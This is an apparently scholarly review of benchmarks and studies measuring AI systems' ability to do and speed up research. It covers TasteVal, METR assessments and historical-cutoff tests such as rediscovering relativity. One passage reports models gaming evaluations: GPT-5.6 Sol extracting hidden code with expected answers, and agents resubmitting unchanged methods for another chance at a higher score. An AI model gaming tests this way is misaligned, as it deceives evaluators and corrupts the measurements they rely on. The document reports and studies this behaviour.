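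RE-Bench followed a month later from METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues set seven research engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster or building a language model without using division or exponentials. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With a two-hour limit, the best agents scored four times as high as people, but people made better use of extra time. They were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32.

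PaperBench (2025), by Giulio Starace and colleagues at OpenAI, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers without the authors' code. The papers' authors helped write the marking schemes, which contain 8,316 items in total. The best agent scored 21 per cent. Reproducing a paper takes a lot of skill, but the agent doesn't have to come up with the idea itself.

### Who supplies what

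Models have improved a great deal since then, and test designers have moved to longer tasks. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks from a collection called AutoLab, such as developing a model or speeding up code for a graphics processor. Each task starts from a working version that experts deliberately left poor, and the agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve it.

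In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents retrain small language models to remove alignment failures, which are faults such as deception where a model doesn't behave as people intend. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model further. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

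The table shows who supplied what in each test. "Representation" here covers the data, the starting code and the required form of an answer.

| Test | Problem | Score | Representation | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench (2024) | Competition organisers | Competition organisers | Competition organisers | Agent, by testing itself on data it sets aside |
| RE-Bench (2024) | Designers | Designers | Designers, with starting code | Scoring program, in most tasks |
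| PaperBench (2025) | Published paper | Marking scheme | Published paper | Agent, by comparing its results with the paper |
| AutoLab tasks (2026) | Experts | Scoring program | Experts, with a starting version | Scoring program |
| TasteVal (2026) | Designers | Designers | Designers | Scoring program |
| TasteVal with a hidden score (2026) | Designers | Designers | Designers | Agent, by building its own tests |
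| Automated alignment researchers (2026) | Researchers | Existing benchmarks | Researchers, who define each fault as a specific behaviour | Benchmark scores and a shared leaderboard |
| Speed-up pilot (2026) | Evaluators | Running time | Existing program | Running time |

In every row, someone other than the agent supplied the problem, the score and most of the representation. The agent contributed a method and sometimes a way to check its own progress. Under Battleday and Gershman's distinction, these are all "easy problems", however difficult the engineering. Other tests cover some of what is missing. In Mao's backtesting and SnyderBench, a system proposes questions, in TASTE it judges proposals, and in UNSATZ it can choose variables. None of these tests has a system pursue its own question through to a result.

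The name of a score can suggest more than the score measures. Li and colleagues calculate a "solution framing" score from how early and how far an agent's best result rises during a run. Although the name sounds like part of problem finding, an agent that quickly found a good setting for a standard method would score well without having framed anything.

### How TasteVal works

Sherburn and Oliver Jaffe, who had both worked on MLE-bench, designed TasteVal to measure how well a model chooses experiments and learns from them. TasteVal divides the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words, and the Coder writes the program, runs it and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model can't do better just by being a better programmer. Each run gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful graphics processor (GPU),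 and can last up to 120 hours in all.

The eight tasks are secret to prevent contamination, but Sherburn and Jaffe published an unused example. The Researcher has about five billion tokens (words or parts of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must pick 500 million to train a small language model. The score measures how well that model predicts new text, with each language counting equally. Since the collection has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, the Researcher has to decide how many times to repeat the Zulu text, as well as which pages to discard. A sensible first experiment gives every language an equal share with no filtering, as a baseline for later selections.

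Sherburn and Jaffe recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task. They had the same Coder and budget as the models, but no AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

To compare a model with an expert, Sherburn and Jaffe calculate a *compute multiplier*:

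1. They take the final score of whichever run ended lower, and call it s.
2. They find how many GPU hours the better run took to reach s. The lower run counts as having taken all 40.
3. They divide the expert's hours by the model's:

multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach s / model's GPU hours to reach s

Suppose an expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours. A model that passes 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5 has a multiplier of 40/20 = 2. A model that finishes at 0.8 after 40 hours, a score the expert passed after 10 hours, has a multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25. Sherburn and Jaffe take the geometric mean over six runs of each task and then over tasks, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1. The comparison fails when a model is much better or worse than the experts, so they compare each model with whichever of three references (GPT-4, Claude Opus 5.0 and the experts)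 is closest to it in age, then convert the results into expert units.

### Faster, but not pulling away

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing as the best expert to reach the same score. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. Sherburn and Jaffe trust the trend more than any single model's figure. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

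The models' final scores show no such acceleration. Relative to the experts' final scores, they have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. Both trends can be right because scores usually rise quickly and then level off. If an expert spends the last 20 of 40 hours getting from 0.95 to 1, a slightly better Researcher might reach 1 in 20 hours and have a multiplier of 2, yet finish only a little ahead. With only eight tasks, the test could have missed a modest acceleration. Still, one would expect this pattern if models were getting quicker at finding good solutions of a familiar kind.

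Newer models also make better use of long runs, which was the agents' weakness in RE-Bench. After 30 GPU hours, 43 per cent of Claude Fable 5.1's runs were still improving, compared with 21 per cent of GPT-5's. Models remain worse than experts at judging whether a result is meaningful. The best human participants began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same training, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Someone who doesn't know how much results vary by chance will also struggle to recognise an anomaly.

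### Looking for inventions

Sherburn and Jaffe also checked whether any model had invented something. Claude Fable 5.0 searched the literature and sorted 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes. Sherburn and Jaffe applied the same classes to the experts' submissions.

| Class | Meaning | Experts' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe, perhaps with new settings | 20% |
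| Composed | Combines published parts, using each much as published | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one published part | 8% |
| Invented | Has at least one structural part that is not in the literature | 0% |

None of the models' 540 submissions counted as invented, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful tenth of runs. The submissions did become somewhat more novel over time. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released in mid-2026, no model had more than one modified submission in 30. Runs with higher multipliers also generally had more submissions that counted as composed or modified.

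The true rate of invention could be above zero even though none of the 540 submissions was an invention. If each submission independently had a probability p of being an invention, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)⁵⁴⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.55 per cent, so a true rate above roughly 0.6 per cent would be unlikely.

But the submissions were not independent, because related models worked on the same eight tasks. If each model's submissions on a given task were either all inventions or all not, there would be only about 140 independent observations, and the limit would be about 2 per cent. In the extreme case, where the task alone determined whether a submission was an invention, there would be eight observations and the limit would be 31 per cent. The limit also doubles if Fable 5.0, in sorting the submissions, recognises only half of real inventions. The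 result is good evidence that models rarely invented anything on these tasks, but much weaker evidence about research in general.

Other studies also found little novelty. Li and colleagues took each of seven models' best solution to each of the 36 AutoLab tasks, 252 in all, and had language models judge whether the approach was novel. The judges rated three solutions (1.2 per cent) as novel, and the strongest solutions mostly adapted or combined established techniques. If the solutions are treated as independent, this result is consistent with a true rate of about 0.2 to 3.4 per cent, so it is compatible with TasteVal's. The seven models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, are older than the best ones in TasteVal.

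*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) seems to show the opposite. It found that in ten MLE-bench competitions, agents' solutions were more novel than those of human medalists but scored lower. GPT-5 rated each solution's novelty from 0 to 4 by how much it differed from the most similar notebook that people had published for the same competition. Each competition had between 877 and 3,747 of these notebooks.

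This test of novelty is easier to pass than TasteVal's. A standard technique that no one had used in that competition would count as novel for Bhushan and colleagues, but as tuned or composed in TasteVal. The human solutions also came from notebooks written after the competitions had ended, when people could copy what had won, which would make their work look conventional. The agents ran on GPT-5 and the small model Qwen3-32B, both well behind current models. The study mainly shows that it is easier to be different than to be both different and better, as the random combinations from the "alien space" method also showed.

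### Are people any different?

These results reflect more than engineering skill. In Klahr and Dunbar's theory, searching the space of experiments is half of scientific discovery, and TasteVal tests that search directly. The search also depends on some understanding of the subject. In a separate test, Sherburn and Jaffe had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between simply repeating the last score and the best that random variation allows. When Sherburn and Jaffe made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance what would make it stop an experiment, as a good scientist does.

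People did not invent anything in TasteVal either, and nearly three-quarters of their submissions combined published parts. On these labels, the experts look much like the better models. But the comparison is too small to show whether people invent more often than models. The percentages suggest there were about 25 human submissions, and finding no inventions among 25 would not be surprising even if people produced them 10 per cent of the time. A fair comparison would need many more people working on the same tasks and judged by the same rules.

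The tasks may also discourage invention in both groups. Someone with 40 hours to raise a score does best by combining methods that will probably work. A new method is likely to do worse at first, as new paradigms often do. An agent that could invent one might therefore have good reason not to try, so its failure to do so is only weak evidence that it can't.

The labels may also miss new paradigms, because they depend on whether a paper's parts are new, and a new paradigm may consist mostly of old parts. The 2015 paper that introduced diffusion models took its central idea from physics, so a strict judge might label it "modified" instead of "invented". Before anyone relies on these labels to detect paradigm-inventing research, somebody should test whether they distinguish human papers that changed a field from those that didn't.

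Chen and colleagues compared automated researchers with people by how well their ideas worked. Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed ways to retrain a model to fix a specific fault, tested them on benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours on an idea for fixing such a fault. The people's 30 ideas covered seven faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

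Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A fairer comparison used 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. Starting from a human idea did not improve the results, which is evidence that agents don't need people to suggest methods for this kind of problem, where a run can test many ideas quickly. The variety of the agents' ideas stayed level or fell slightly while their scores kept rising, and variety was unrelated to how well they did. On a problem with a clear score, refining a few ideas seems to work about as well as searching widely, but this may not hold where nobody knows what a good answer looks like.

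### When the agent has to decide what to measure

Scientists often have to work out for themselves how to tell whether they are making progress. Sherburn and Jaffe made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The lower multipliers also understate how well the models compare with people, because the experts had seen their scores and would presumably have done worse without them too.

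Both models nearly always built their own tests to replace the missing score. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data resembling what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, and those results often predicted the hidden score badly. Newer models may be getting better at choosing what to measure, although people still gave these models their goal.

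In June, METR (2026) found a similar weakness in Claude Mythos 5. The model completed some difficult software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could do, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. This is only one task, but it required choices more like Lavoisier's than a task with a ready-made score does.

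Supplying a score also lets an agent succeed without solving the problem. In another evaluation that month, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures reliable. Chen and colleagues detected cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score, in 2.4 per cent of their 1,601 runs.

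### Evidence from inside AI companies

Results from real research projects are less artificial than benchmark results but harder to interpret. In September, METR (2026) examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Its five tasks included a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model concluded that Opus 5.5 was "far from substituting" for the company's research staff, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It added that external testing was consistent with this.

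The speedrun also shows how quickly evidence about AI research ability can go out of date. In August The Decoder reported on a METR study that compared how much money agents and people needed to make the same progress. Agents were competitive only when spending was no higher than the low thousands of dollars, while people had put an estimated $250,000 worth of effort into the contest. The study covered only models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. By November METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, largely because it performed strongly on a budget version of the speedrun. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

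The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI (findings summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

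This does not necessarily contradict the September conclusion. The later study had far more access and included newer internal models, and its estimate is uncertain enough to allow for less than a doubling. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors.

The study measured the speed of progress, not the originality of the ideas behind it. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, though employees saw early signs that it soon might. If the summary is accurate, a company can roughly double its pace while people still make the most important decisions. In other METR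 work, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure, which suggests that such estimates will become less certain.

### Faster progress without new paradigms

Even if AI never invents a paradigm, it could greatly speed up AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers must be working if progress has doubled. Suppose capabilities used to grow by two units a year, one from more computing power for training and one from better algorithms. If computing power still adds one unit a year, doubling the total to four requires three from algorithms, so algorithms must improve three times as fast as before.

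Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing for experiments)

With no extra computing for experiments, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour, the top of Cotra's range of four to nine. Since researchers use up the easy improvements first, Cotra thinks the figure today may be about ten, close to the twelve that Anthropic staff informally estimate. These numbers depend heavily on the simple model, but none of them requires AI to have a new kind of idea, because doing normal science ten times as fast would be enough to triple the rate.

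Whether that can continue depends on how many improvements remain within current methods. Sherburn and Jaffe warn that progress on TasteVal may slow if further gains start to require novel ideas. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Kuhn's account also suggests that speeding up normal science could bring a crisis sooner, because normal science turns up anomalies. Someone would then need to invent a way to resolve the crisis.

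The gap makes a large difference to forecasts. Sherburn and Jaffe put their three-month trend, expressed relative to models' general capability, into the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI might speed up its own development. The share of simulations in which better research taste alone makes progress faster and faster rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that models get better at choosing problems as quickly as they get better at choosing experiments. SnyderBench found otherwise in political science, where models' study designs improved much more than their questions.

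Sherburn and Jaffe based a second calculation on an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. They found that algorithmic progress could sustain itself under most of the plausible assumptions if AI directed every experiment and laboratories spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of the research budget still went to people, progress could sustain itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and under none of them once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. Progress could therefore be considerably slower if people still had to choose problems and decide what counts as success, even if AI did everything else.

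The consequences for safety may be more serious, because some AI companies also hope to automate alignment research. Chen and colleagues show that agents can already reduce faults such as deception, flattery and the leaking of private information when benchmarks exist for them. The improvements carried over to larger models and to a benchmark the agents had not seen. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the results.

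They distinguish this work from problems that are hard to supervise, such as overseeing systems more capable than people or getting a model to reveal what it knows. People may miss an automated researcher's mistakes on those problems because they have no trusted score to check its work against. Nobody has established that solving these problems requires a new paradigm, and better benchmarks might turn some of them into engineering problems. But if they require new concepts, the tests so far give little reason to expect current agents to supply them, and faster progress in capabilities would leave people less time to develop those concepts themselves.

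## Asking an AI to repeat a historical revolution

One way to test whether an AI system can come up with new concepts is to choose a theory that once required them, such as relativity, give the system only what people knew beforehand, and see whether it reaches the theory. Mao used a historical cutoff like this to score research questions, and others have proposed using one for whole theories. Nobody would have to wait decades to learn whether the theory mattered, because we already know it did. But the people who assemble the texts, write the prompts and mark the answers also know the theory, and they can easily help the system without meaning to.

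### Three proposals

Yin (2024), in *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist*, lists seven discoveries for an AI agent to repeat.

| Discovery | What the agent works with |
|---|---|
| Kepler's laws, and that the planets orbit the sun | A program that gives positions in the night sky |
| The laws of inertia and of falling bodies | The computer game Minecraft |
| The equation of a vibrating string | Simulated strings |
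| Maxwell's equations | A simulator of electricity and magnetism |
| An accurate numerical method for solving differential equations | Mathematical software |
| Huffman coding, a compact way to store text as 0s and 1s | A large body of text |
| A fast way to sort a list | Many examples of sorted lists |

Yin bars the agent from training on human writing, because clues to famous discoveries are scattered throughout it. This rules out every current language model. It is also why the list has no chemistry, biology or geology, where an agent could not make much progress with data and simulations alone.

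Some of the tests require less than they seem to. In the first, an agent earns only a bonus for recognising that the Earth orbits the sun. It could therefore pass with Tycho Brahe's model, in which the other planets orbit the sun while the sun circles a motionless Earth, without making Copernicus's change. The third requires the agent to invent calculus, since otherwise it could find the string's equation by fitting a formula, but Yin also lets it use SymPy, a mathematics program with a command for differentiating. Minecraft is also a strange place to study falling bodies, because stone blocks don't fall there, yet Yin's sample program puts one in mid-air and checks on it a second later.

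In the best-known proposal, from Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, developers would train a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis described this test at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Zhang Jiaxin (2026) in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*.

The cutoff year determines which discoveries the model would have to make itself. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the sun's gravity bends starlight. A thorough collection of texts up to 1911 would contain both papers. The model would still have to find the curvature of space and time and the final equations, which was hard for Einstein. But Zahavy says a language model cannot arrive at the equivalence principle itself, so testing that claim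 requires a cutoff before 1907.

In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld set out a fuller procedure, which they call the Einstein Test:

1. Developers submit their system's design and training method.
2. A committee of experts then picks a past breakthrough and collects what people knew before it.
3. The system learns from this collection and receives a description of the problems that scientists of the time faced.
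4. The system can ask for experiments. The experts supply the result if people at the time had it or could have obtained it.
5. The experts check whether the system's answer is formally equivalent to the historical theory, or better.

The fourth step improves on a plain cutoff because a system's requests would show what it suspects. Benrimoh and colleagues also describe a forward-looking half, in which a system with all of today's knowledge tries to make a new breakthrough in a chosen field. They think a system that succeeds with past discoveries could have the potential to make new ones. They don't specify how many discoveries a system should have to repeat or how much time it would have.

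### Models trained on old books

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, has made the most direct attempt by training a model called Machina Mirabilis only on text from before 1900, hoping it would produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. The model is small by current standards, with 3.29 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

According to Zhang Jiaxin, Hla described to the model phenomena already observable at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. For the photoelectric effect, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which sounds like Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate units, or quanta. It did not develop the idea, and it failed in most cases. It usually imitated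 the phrasing of old texts without grasping how the phenomena were related.

Even the near miss was some way from the discovery. Einstein proposed that each quantum has an energy hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is Planck's constant. An electron that absorbs one therefore leaves the metal with an energy of at most:

K = hν − W

W is the energy an electron needs to escape from the metal. The equation explains why brighter light releases more electrons but not faster ones. Independent pulses with no link to frequency don't explain this. The phrase may not have been new either, because in 1897 the physicist George Stokes had explained X-rays as a succession of independent pulses. Searching the training texts for similar passages would help to show whether the model's phrase was new or repeated from them.

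In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its cutoff is too late for relativity, but they suggest asking such models for later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines. So far they have reported a more modest test, in which they showed models trained on pre-1931 text some programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. The models got a few right, all one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Though the change is tiny, it would be hard to explain as something the model had read.

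The cutoff was less secure than Levine and colleagues had intended. They had trained a classifier to remove documents containing anachronisms, but an earlier version of the model with 7 billion parameters clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and about the New Deal. The larger model also contained some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

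### Disguising a modern problem

Another approach is to keep the modern model and disguise the problem. The 2025 abstract of *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, proposed rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's vocabulary, so that a model could not recite the answer. This works best for discoveries that few people have written about, since a model could recognise special relativity from its equations even if the puzzle called light "signal A".

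The current version of *AInstein* uses conference papers instead of landmark discoveries, and it removes the solution instead of the vocabulary. A language model turned the abstracts of 1,214 papers from a 2025 machine learning conference into statements of the problem alone. Other models then proposed solutions and revised them in response to criticism. A judge rated about 74 per cent of the solutions from the strongest model, GPT-OSS-120B, as feasible and complete, but only 19 per cent matched the published approach.

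Mishra and colleagues take this gap as evidence of real problem solving. It does show that the models were not mainly reciting the papers, but they may still have been recalling other known methods. In one example, the paper had borrowed from models of brain cells, while both AI models proposed well-established statistical techniques. In another, researchers had sped up AI agents by copying a trick from computer processors, which start the next step before confirming that it is needed. Both AI models suggested routine measures such as storing results for reuse. This resembles the difficulty with distant analogies seen in other tests, though these models are now old.

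Twenty experts compared proposals blind, and in 73.5 per cent of decided comparisons they judged the models' solution more likely to solve the problem than the published one. But nobody carried out the proposals, and in Si, Yang and Hashimoto's study the AI ideas lost most of their advantage when they were carried out. The low rate of matches is also a problem for historical tests, because a grader who looks only for the historical answer may reject a different one that works.

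### Leakage

Later knowledge can get into a historical model in many ways. Levine and colleagues mention misdated documents and old books with modern introductions or footnotes. They also found that modern AI systems used to transcribe scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, also had to remove library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes from the texts they used to train their model, TypewriterLM. Modern knowledge can also leak in when developers teach a model to answer questions, because they usually do this with the help of a modern model. For talkie, Claude models judged the answers and took part in practice conversations. Luo and colleagues allowed the answers in their training examples to use only words from the historical passages they were based on, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".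 This limits leakage, although Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions.

A very small leak of later text could spoil the test. TypewriterLM's collection has about 54 billion tokens. If one in 100,000 came from after the cutoff, that would be 540,000 tokens, or about four books, any one of which might explain relativity.

Developers usually check a cutoff by measuring how much later events surprise the model:

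surprise = −log₂ P(description of the event) / length of the description in bytes

P is the probability the model gives to the description. Levine and colleagues applied this measure to nearly 5,000 events and found that surprise rose after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in historical models, while a modern model's surprise stayed comparatively flat.

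Rising surprise at later events is weaker evidence of a clean cutoff than it seems. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of Classical Chinese with an 1840 cutoff, found that surprise at later events, measured relative to modern models, also rises in models without that cutoff. It rose even in a model trained on the chronicle from which the events were taken. An average can also hide a small leak. Surprise rose clearly in talkie, even though text about the United Nations had leaked into its training data.

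Testers would do better to look for leaks near the discovery. They could search the texts for later terms such as "photon" and ask the model about other physics from just after the cutoff. They could also train a second copy with one popular book on relativity added to its training texts. Similar answers from the original model and the second copy would suggest a leak.

Telling a modern model to forget later science is not a substitute for using a model that never learned it. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) studies prompts that tell a model to answer as if its memory ended on a certain date. Such a prompt may stop a model from mentioning relativity, but nobody could be sure that relativity had not guided its answer.

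### Prompts that contain the discovery

A tester has to tell the model what to work on, and this can give away the hardest part. Hla's prompt about the lift did this by supplying the start of Einstein's argument. A model that replied that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable would be completing that argument.

The guidance Benrimoh and colleagues suggest for special relativity has a similar flaw. They warn against a "guiding hand", but one of their examples is to ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Time dilation is a consequence of the theory, and nobody measured it until 1938, so a physicist in 1904 had no such fact to explain.

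The tester's choice of evidence can also give the model a hint. In 1902, Philipp Lenard published experiments showing the most puzzling feature of the photoelectric effect, which is that brighter light does not make the electrons faster. If the model was trained only on text from before 1900, the tester has to add this result to the prompt, which draws the model's attention to the fact that matters.

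Testers could instead use problems that scientists listed at the time. In a 1900 lecture, Lord Kelvin described two "clouds" over physics: experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and gases held less heat than theory predicted. The first problem led to relativity, and the second was connected to quantum theory. Kelvin's list is famous partly because its problems proved so important, so a fair test would draw on many such lists, including lists of problems that led nowhere. Testers should also run each prompt with and without the suspected hint to measure how much of the success is due to it.

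### Models too small to tell

Historical models are weak, and a weak model would fail to repeat a revolution whether or not language models can invent theories. Luo and colleagues tested several historical models on ARC, a benchmark of school science questions. Most of the questions had four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
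|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder questions. Some of its errors come from questions about things that did not exist in 1900. When Levine and colleagues removed anachronistic questions from their own tests, the gap between talkie and a modern model shrank by about half. Even allowing for this, Hla's model could hardly be expected to discover relativity.

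Part of the weakness comes from the texts. When Levine and colleagues trained models on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books, the models reached only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. All three historical models in the table were trained mainly or only on English, whereas Einstein and Planck published in German and Henri Poincaré mostly in French. The Royal Society's scientific papers make up 0.13 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text, though some of the books are scientific too.

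The most useful control is the "modern twin" that Levine and colleagues built, a model with the same design and amount of training as the historical model but trained on modern text. If the twin cannot follow Einstein's reasoning even after reading about relativity, the historical model's failure to invent relativity shows only that both models are too weak. Testers could also give the historical model ordinary physics problems from its period, such as Cambridge examination questions from the 1890s.

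Larger historical models are possible. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would still be far behind current systems, and the amount of text written before 1931 is limited.

The alternative is to test a current model on a discovery made after its training ended, as Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has suggested. *InquiTree* (2026) does this with recent research papers and reports that agents falter on work published after their cutoff. This solves the problem of size, but few recent papers are revolutionary, and it may take decades to find out which ones are.

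### Graders who know the answer

A grader who knows about light quanta will see them in the phrase "independent pulses", which a grader in 1900 would probably have read as a remark about waves. The risk of reading a discovery into a vague answer grows with the number of attempts, because a model that produces thousands of vague statements will eventually produce one that sounds prophetic. Testers should therefore report how many answers they collected and decide what counts as success before reading any of them.

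*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how easily an empty answer can meet a reasonable-looking standard. It examines the common requirement that the variables in a simplified model of a physical system predict their own future. A model that represents every state as zero does this perfectly, since zero is always followed by zero, and it passed for 124 of 129 chaotic systems. The paper recommends measuring how often a standard accepts answers known to be empty and how often it accepts genuine ones.

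Testers could check the graders of historical tests in the same way, by mixing the model's answers with period-sounding nonsense and reworded passages from Einstein's papers to see which the graders accept. Graders who reject all the nonsense might still accept wrong answers. In one of the paper's other experiments, a test for identifying what parts of a neural network represent rejected all 16 empty candidates, but an independent experiment supported only 45 per cent of the real candidates the test accepted.

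An independent check on a theory is to ask the model to use it. A model that proposed pulses of light could say what happens to the electrons when the light's frequency doubles. For general relativity, testers could ask how far a ray of starlight bends as it grazes the sun:

δ = 4GM / (c²R)

G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the sun's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. The result is 1.75 arcseconds. The equivalence principle alone gives half as much, close to the value Einstein published in 1911. Regardless of how eloquently it describes gravity, a model that answers 0.87 has got about as far as Einstein had by 1911, and one that answers 1.75 has gone further.

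### Famous successes

All the proposals use theories that turned out to be right, so they favour a model that always attacks accepted ideas. A test of anomalies would have the same bias if it included Mercury's orbit, which required a new theory of gravity, but left out Uranus's, which the discovery of Neptune explained.

The test should also include episodes in which the new idea turned out to be wrong. In 1867 Kelvin proposed that atoms are vortices in the ether, an elegant theory that was wrong. In 1903 René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, N-rays, and other French scientists reported confirming it before Robert Wood showed in 1904 that it did not exist. A good system should doubt N-rays and still take radioactivity seriously. Less famous discoveries would help too, partly because later books mention them less often, so the answers are less likely to leak into the training data.

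Seven tests are also too few to give a precise result. Yin would regard passing most of them as a sign of being on the right path. But if an agent passed four of seven similar tests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 18 to 90 per cent.

### How close Lorentz and Poincaré came

Special relativity is an awkward test case because other people had nearly reached it. By 1904 Lorentz had worked out how to convert one observer's measurements of place and time into those of another moving at speed v:

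x′ = γ(x − vt)
t′ = γ(t − vx/c²)
where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Lorentz considered t′, which he called "local time", a mathematical aid, and thought true time was the time measured at rest in the ether. Poincaré came closer to special relativity. The table shows how much was in print at different dates.

| End of | Already in print | Main steps remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1887 | Michelson and Morley's failure to detect motion through the ether | Almost everything |
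| 1895 | The contraction of moving bodies, and an early form of local time | The exact equations and what they mean |
| 1900 | Poincaré's doubts about simultaneity, and his account of local time as what clocks show when people set them by light signals | The exact equations, and a general principle |
| 1904 | Lorentz's equations, and Poincaré's principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion | Giving up the ether and deriving the equations from principles |

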